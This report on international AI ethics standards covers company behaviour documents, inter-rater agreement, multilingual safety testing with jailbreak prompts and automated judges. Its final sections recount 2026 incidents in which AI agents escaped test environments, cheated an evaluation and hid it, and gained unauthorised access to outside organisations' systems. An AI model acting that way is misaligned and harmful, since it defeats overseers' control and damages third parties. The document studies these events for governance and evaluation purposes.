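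Anthropic also asks its model, Claude, to consider how much difference its help would make and whether it would cause the harm directly or through someone else's free choice. Claude should imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same request and choose the best response to them as a group, which makes the decision more like a policy. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix probably want to avoid an accident, so it makes sense to answer.

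Anthropic's hard constraints are the exception to this weighing. Claude should not break one even when given a persuasive argument for doing so, and a strong argument should make it more suspicious. The constraints apply mainly to flagrant cases, where Claude would know, or think it quite likely, that it was doing something prohibited. This avoids some problems with borderline cases but leaves them to judgement.

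Neither company lists misleading political messages among the things its models must never write. OpenAI allows persuasive political content for a general audience but not content meant to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, so its model could probably write the single message but should refuse the 50,000 tailored versions. Anthropic's honesty rules cover Claude's sincere assertions, so persuasive writing that a user requests does not count as lying. Whether Claude should help the volunteer depends on the likely harm, including harm to democratic debate. Claude would probably reach the same verdicts as OpenAI's model, though judging by likely harm leaves more room for a different result.

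### Testing the documents with hard cases

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues, tests how well such documents guide models. The researchers took 3,307 values that an earlier project had found in Claude's conversations and used AI to generate more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one example, a user asks about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, which could help a business but treat poorer customers unfairly.

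Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The scores differed significantly between models in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency, and Google's Gemini gave more weight to emotional connection.

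Disagreement between models was also a good sign of problems in the documents. The researchers compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec. When the models disagreed strongly, all five violated the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as when they largely agreed. In these cases, some of its principles contradicted each other, and others were too vague to determine an answer. For instance, a model may be told to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping those who might cause harm.

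Three AI models judged whether the answers complied with the Model Spec, and they often disagreed too. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that moderate. The judges had the same document and answers, so some of the disagreement probably came from unclear wording, though the judges may also have made mistakes.

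The study looked for hard cases, so its figures are a poor guide to how often models disagree on everyday requests. It also used models and documents from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its constitution. The method is still useful to governments. A committee could generate cases where the OECD principles conflict, see where models or officials disagree, and clarify those parts of the text first. It would find many more conflicts this way than its members could think of themselves.

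### Who can contest a company's rules

There is a good case that behaviour documents have become the working worldwide standard. They include an order of priority and guidance on particular cases, which the OECD and UNESCO texts lack, and developers use them to shape models used in many countries. When the volunteer asks for his message, OpenAI's rule on political manipulation will probably affect the answer more than any declaration his government has signed.

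But there are several such documents, they differ, and developers do not have to follow one another's. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its internal parameters, can retrain it to ignore the developer's rules. In China, the law and the national standard on generative AI also constrain what a public chatbot may say. In the stress-testing study, even a company's own models did not always follow its document. It is more accurate to call these documents the most detailed standards in use than a single world standard.

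Companies also choose the terms of the debate. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16. In 2024 alone, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times. OpenAI may discuss ethical questions under other names, so the count doesn't show that it ignores them. But calling an issue "safety" can make it sound like a technical matter for engineers, while calling it "ethics" invites outsiders to ask whose values the company has chosen.

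So far, a company's largest customers and its staff have been best placed to contest its rules. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the company refused to lift those limits. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. Many people would welcome Anthropic's refusal, but a company could also use this power to refuse a government for bad reasons.

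Ordinary users have much less influence. They can complain or switch to another chatbot, and some have taken part in consultations such as OpenAI's, where the company kept the final decision. The councillor in the example may not be a user. If a chatbot wrote the misleading messages about her, she could write to the developer, but no independent body would decide whether the developer's rules allowed them.

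A partial remedy from The Future Society's workshop is for regulators to measure whether companies keep to the limits they have already set themselves. This would be quick to introduce, because governments would not need to agree on new wording. But it would give companies a reason to promise less, and it would not help the councillor if the developer's rules allowed the messages. Regulators could also require developers to publish their reasons for each important rule and to answer objections from people the rule affects, including people in countries where the developer has no office.

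## Checking whether different judges reach the same verdict

Developers can publish their reasons and governments can sign the same principles without anyone checking whether two people applying those principles would agree about a case. According to *AI explained*, a UN India article about a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, more than 40 frameworks and guidelines for governing AI exist, but people rarely test whether they work.

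Agreement is fairly easy to test. Officials from several countries can read the same descriptions of what AI systems did, judge them separately and compare their verdicts. The two officials who disagreed about the headache chatbot would have discovered their dispute in an afternoon if they had both judged a hundred of its answers. Comparing which principles they had signed would not have revealed it, because both accepted that the chatbot should be safe.

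### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a Kenyan and a Norwegian assessor read the same 100 answers from a medical chatbot, and each calls 20 of them harmful.

| | Norwegian: harmful | Norwegian: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Kenyan: acceptable | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds like a lot. But two people who each picked 20 answers at random would also agree on most of them. They would both call an answer harmful 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both call it acceptable 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance alone would give agreement on about 68 answers. Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

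kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers often describe 0.38 as "fair", but a patient might disagree, because the assessors agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them called harmful. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, covers more than two judges. It was 0.42 for three AI models applying OpenAI's Model Spec.

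Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harm is rare. If two assessors each call two answers in 100 harmful, but not the same two, they agree on 96% of the answers, yet kappa is slightly below zero. If both call every answer acceptable, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 100%. A useful set of test cases therefore includes a fair number of harmful answers and plenty of difficult ones.

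A single measure of agreement also doesn't always show what the judges disagree about. Suppose the Norwegian marks as harmful the same 20 answers as the Kenyan, plus 20 more. They again agree on 80 answers, but kappa is now 0.55. These two assessors may rank the answers in the same order and differ only in strictness, so they might resolve their disagreement by negotiating a pass mark. That would not work in the original example, because each assessor objected to answers that the other accepted.

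A hundred answers are also too few for a precise result. The 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.38 would run from about 0.13 to 0.62, or from hardly any agreement to a good deal of it. With 1,000 answers, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.45.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. Two judges who both believe that sudden headaches are never dangerous could agree on all 100 answers, for a kappa of 1, and both be wrong about every answer that told someone with such a headache to lie down. Where a verdict depends on medical facts, someone should also compare it with what happened to patients.

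### Differences between countries and within them

For *D3CODE* (2024), researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to judge how offensive social media comments were. Each person rated 40 items from 0 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive), according to a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). Five inoffensive control items checked whether participants understood the question. The researchers avoided professional raters, whose training might affect their answers and who tend to come from a limited range of cultures. Ratings differed significantly between regions, and people's moral concerns partly explained the differences.

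The researchers deliberately favoured comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. This made disagreement easier to study, but people would probably agree more often about ordinary comments. Offence is also a poor measure of harm. For example, a chatbot that politely told a woman with a bleed around the brain to lie down could harm her without offending anyone.

Judgements can differ significantly between countries and still differ much more among people within each country. Suppose people in two countries rate how harmful an AI's answer is, from 0 to 5. The average is 2 in one country and 3 in the other, and in both countries about two-thirds of the ratings lie within 1.5 points of the average. The difference between the countries then accounts for only about 10% of the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the ratings are, and differences among people in the same country account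 for the rest. If one person from each country judged the answer, the person from the more lenient country would rate it as more harmful about a third of the time.

These figures are invented, but the Meta-led survey of 15,000 people also found wide differences within each of its five countries when people chose between chatbots' responses. An international panel with one judge per country could therefore easily mistake a personal difference for a national one. With 30 judges per country, it could usually detect the one-point gap in the example. It could also show how many people disagreed with the majority in their own country, which a government might choose not to report.

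### Testing two models in ten languages

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes or similar offices to test advanced models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by nine participants in an international network of these bodies. Singapore led the work with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

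The team started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). It included some harmless prompts to see whether the models handled them sensibly. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, though some languages had only part of the set. They then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which newer models have since overtaken. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its verdicts.

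Human judges found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than those in English, and resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area. On privacy, however, English answers were worse than those in other languages, trailing the best language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. A regulator who tested only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model performs in other languages.

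A literal translation can test something different from the original. For example, leaving English names in a Telugu prompt produces a mixture of languages that few users would write. Machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy editing because it kept producing Mandarin. Some prompts also relied on a particular country's law. One treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as still in copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after the end of the year Eliot died. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so the same answer could help someone break the law in Britain but not in Canada.

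Manners also affected the results. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers might find rude. In Cantonese, a model sometimes steered the user towards a legal alternative without saying no. An assessor who counted only explicit refusals would conclude that models refused less often in these languages, even if they didn't give dangerous help more often.

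### Automated judges

People cannot read every answer a widely used model gives, so developers and regulators increasingly use language models as judges. In the joint test, the automated judge disagreed with the human assessors on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Answers on which the automated judge and people disagreed | Kappa, if each accepted 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
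| Japanese | 18.9% | 0.41 |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 0.53 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | 0.67 |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 0.72 |
| French | 8.3% | 0.74 |
| Korean | 6.7% | 0.79 |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less | 0.84 or more |

The percentages seem low partly because most answers were acceptable. The kappas in the last column are illustrations, not results from the test. If the automated judge and the Japanese assessors had each accepted 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% by chance, so their actual agreement of 81.1% would be much less impressive than it sounds.

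When the automated judge made mistakes, it also tended to be too lenient. Most often, it accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A regulator who relied on this judge would probably think the models safer than the human assessors did, and the gap would be larger in Japanese than in English.

Some of these cases are not clear mistakes. In one, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The automated judge called this acceptable, but the human assessor thought the detail and tone encouraged an invasion of privacy. Another reasonable person might agree with the automated judge, because a testing company's website would contain most of the same information.

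The joint test cannot show whether the institutes would have agreed with one another, because each assessed one to three languages, most languages had few assessors, and there was little cross-checking. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, not to subjective judgement. This is encouraging, but Kenyan and Japanese assessors would have to judge the same answers before their agreement could be measured with a kappa. They could easily judge the same English answers from the test.

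*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports the network's later test of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The test used two automated judges instead of one, and people recorded more about each answer. The organisers also translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task to see whether this changed the judges' reasoning. A second automated judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but two similar models could easily overlook the same harmful answer.

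Other research confirms that automated judges are not consistent enough across languages for a worldwide standard. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave five models the same items in different languages and found that a model's verdict often changed with the language, with an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the country's AI safety institute, found that disagreement between automated judges also depends on the type of harm.

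*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that compared automated judges with people. In one, agreement between the two averaged a kappa of 0.49 when they chose the better of two answers but only 0.31 when they scored a single answer. Agreement was especially low in some Indian languages, including Bengali. But their paired choices produced fairly similar rankings of models, with about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. A ministry may therefore be able to rely on automated judges to find the better of two chatbots, but not to decide whether either is good enough to approve.

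### Why judges disagree

Judges can disagree because someone made a mistake, because the instructions are unclear, because they assume different facts or laws, or because they have different values. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before renegotiating a principle.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A judge changes her verdict when she sees the case again | Repeat some cases, train the judges and use a second reader |
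| Unclear instructions | Judges agree once someone explains the rule | Rewrite the rule and add examples |
| Different facts or laws | Judges imagine different users or countries | Put these details in the description of the case |
| Different values | Judges understand one another's reasons and still disagree | Negotiate, or allow local variation |

The joint test contained examples of the first three. Assessors sometimes changed their own verdicts when they saw a prompt again. They were unsure whether a detailed factual description of a crime counted as "enabling" it, which the instructions could have specified. The Eliot prompt needed to specify a country. Assessors also had to give a verdict even on answers that made no sense, until the organisers added a category for them. Before that, two assessors who agreed an answer was gibberish could have given it opposite verdicts.

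The hospital chatbot is a better example of different values. Suppose both officials know that the mother has never said who should hear her results first, that the law allows either choice, and that the son means well. If one official still wants the chatbot to tell her directly and the other wants it to go through her son, more training will not make them agree. Calling the official with the less common view mistaken would only hide the disagreement.

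To find out why judges disagree, organisers can first give them a few cases twice, then clarify the instructions and the facts, and finally let them discuss the cases they still disagree on. Any remaining disagreement is probably about values, although tiredness and pride can also stop people from changing their minds.

Instructions can be too detailed. If a rule said the chatbot must always tell the patient first, both officials would find the case easy and kappa would be close to 1. But that would measure how well they follow the rule, not whether they accept it. It would help to ask each judge what verdict the standard requires and then what verdict she thinks is right. If judges agree on the first question but not on the second, the wording is clear and some of them want to change it. If they disagree on the first, the drafters need to make the wording clearer.

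### The agent incidents of 2026

Governments and companies had to judge a real case in 2026, when AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions between May and July, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

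The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) later reported that the European Commission was investigating an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents had ignored instructions and taken control of a German website in May. The Australian government's disclosure about its health statistics database came two weeks later.

Hardly anyone defended what the agents did. Official reactions differed more over what kind of failure it was, who should be held responsible and which rules applied.

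| Who judged | What went wrong | Who should act | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Neglected security, and training that can give agents goals of their own | Left to decision-makers | Research, and practice in other high-risk fields |
| European Commission | Possible failures to assess and reduce risks | The developers | The EU's AI Act |
| US authorities | Described variously as hacking and a data breach | The companies, under American authorities | Domestic investigations |
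| China | "Overstepping" by American agents, in state media | Governments together | Support for shared global governance |
| OpenAI | Missed warning signs | OpenAI, with international cooperation | Its own technical report |

### How the UN panel and its critics saw it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 independent experts from all regions. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

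The incident is a borderline case by that definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks but eventually stopped them. The panel said this was no assurance that people could control more capable agents, and it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It also made no recommendations, so its brief is closer to an explanation than a verdict.

Several critics thought this explanation placed too little responsibility on the company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what their developers had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few limits. They would rely on liability, which can be applied without settling whether AI might one day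 threaten humanity. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly objects that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

The critics are right that a model cannot pay compensation or change its own test environment. But the two explanations are compatible, and the panel gave some weight to both. A company can be at fault for poor security and also have trained agents with goals that nobody intended. The explanations lead to different remedies. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but if the panel is right about training, better security may not be enough to stop agents that understand their safeguards and plan around them. Liability would give companies a reason to work on both problems, though the panel noted that courts would have to decide difficult questions about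 causation and reasonable care.

### The European Commission and the exemption for research

The Commission had a law to apply, and its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

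The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also reported that the EU's rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

An exemption makes sense because regulators want developers to look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, and a company that feared a fine for every failed test might test less or disclose less. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though it is hard to say whether that phrase applies here. An agent that enters another company's systems is acting in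 the real world, but OpenAI had not planned to test it there.

The Commission may have another way to bring a case. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not reached a verdict. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, which the panel did not need to ask because it was not deciding a legal case.

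### The United States, China and the companies

American officials did not reach a single judgement either. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. The Senate inquiry's announcement mentioned hacking and existential risk, while Alabama and Montana described a data breach. The choice of words affects what investigators look for. Those investigating a data breach would usually ask whose information leaked and whether the company protected it, but not whether its training methods are sound. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up building the company's defence.

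The United States and China took opposite sides on international controls at the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). They disagreed about who should make the rules, which is a different question from whether the agents had done harm.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the UN panel's brief in Shang (2026), *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*. The headline calls the agents American and says they "overstepped the bounds". The article explains the panel's concerns about training and about failures that cross borders, but omits the panel's finding that basic security had been neglected. A short news report has to leave something out, and this one is not a government statement, so it is only weak evidence of how Chinese officials judged the incident. But it shows how readers in two countries could learn of the same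 assessment and form different ideas of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI judged itself fairly harshly in its technical report, which said that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation run, and that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for global cooperation at the UN and warned that people could lose control of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both positions may be sincere, but a company has an interest in presenting its own failure as a global problem.

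Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that dozens of firms led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source AI for defending computer systems. Many of these firms had just urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. They and the UN panel could agree that the breach was harmful and still recommend very different policies, since others feared that open models would soon be capable of similar breaches.

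### Whether the shared principles made a difference

The OECD principles cover the agents' behaviour quite well, since few people would deny that breaking into another company is "undesired behaviour". But the safety principle requires only a means of stopping such behaviour. OpenAI saw the problem in May and let the evaluation continue, but it could argue that it met this requirement because it had a way to stop the agents, even though it used it too late. The duty to manage risks, under the accountability principle, is a better basis for criticism, though it doesn't specify what adequate management would have been.

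The judgements seem to have depended very little on these texts. The Commission used its own law, and American authorities opened domestic investigations. The panel relied on technical evidence and compared AI with aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Breaking into computer systems was illegal in most countries long before anyone wrote AI principles, so officials would almost certainly have condemned the incidents without those principles.

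The principles may still have helped indirectly. EU lawmakers drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system when they wrote the AI Act, and the duty to assess and reduce risks is a more exact version of the principles' guidance. Shared language also made it easier to respond quickly. The October report on the Commission's inquiry was headed "AI must remain under human direction", and the same words appear in the September call that Finland and Norway led. But here the incidents mostly influenced the principle, not the other way round. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen also pointed to the summer's cases when she argued for an international agreement.

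An obvious break-in is too easy a case to show whether governments share a standard. They could learn more if each separately judged variations on it. In one, the agents leave the test environment but the company stops them before they reach anyone else. In another, they enter an outside system whose owner had agreed to the test. In a third, they find a weakness in a stranger's system, do no damage and report it to the owner. Officials might call the third case harmful because nobody gave permission, or beneficial because the owner can now repair the weakness. If their verdicts differed, the governments could then ask each official which words in the principles they had relied on.
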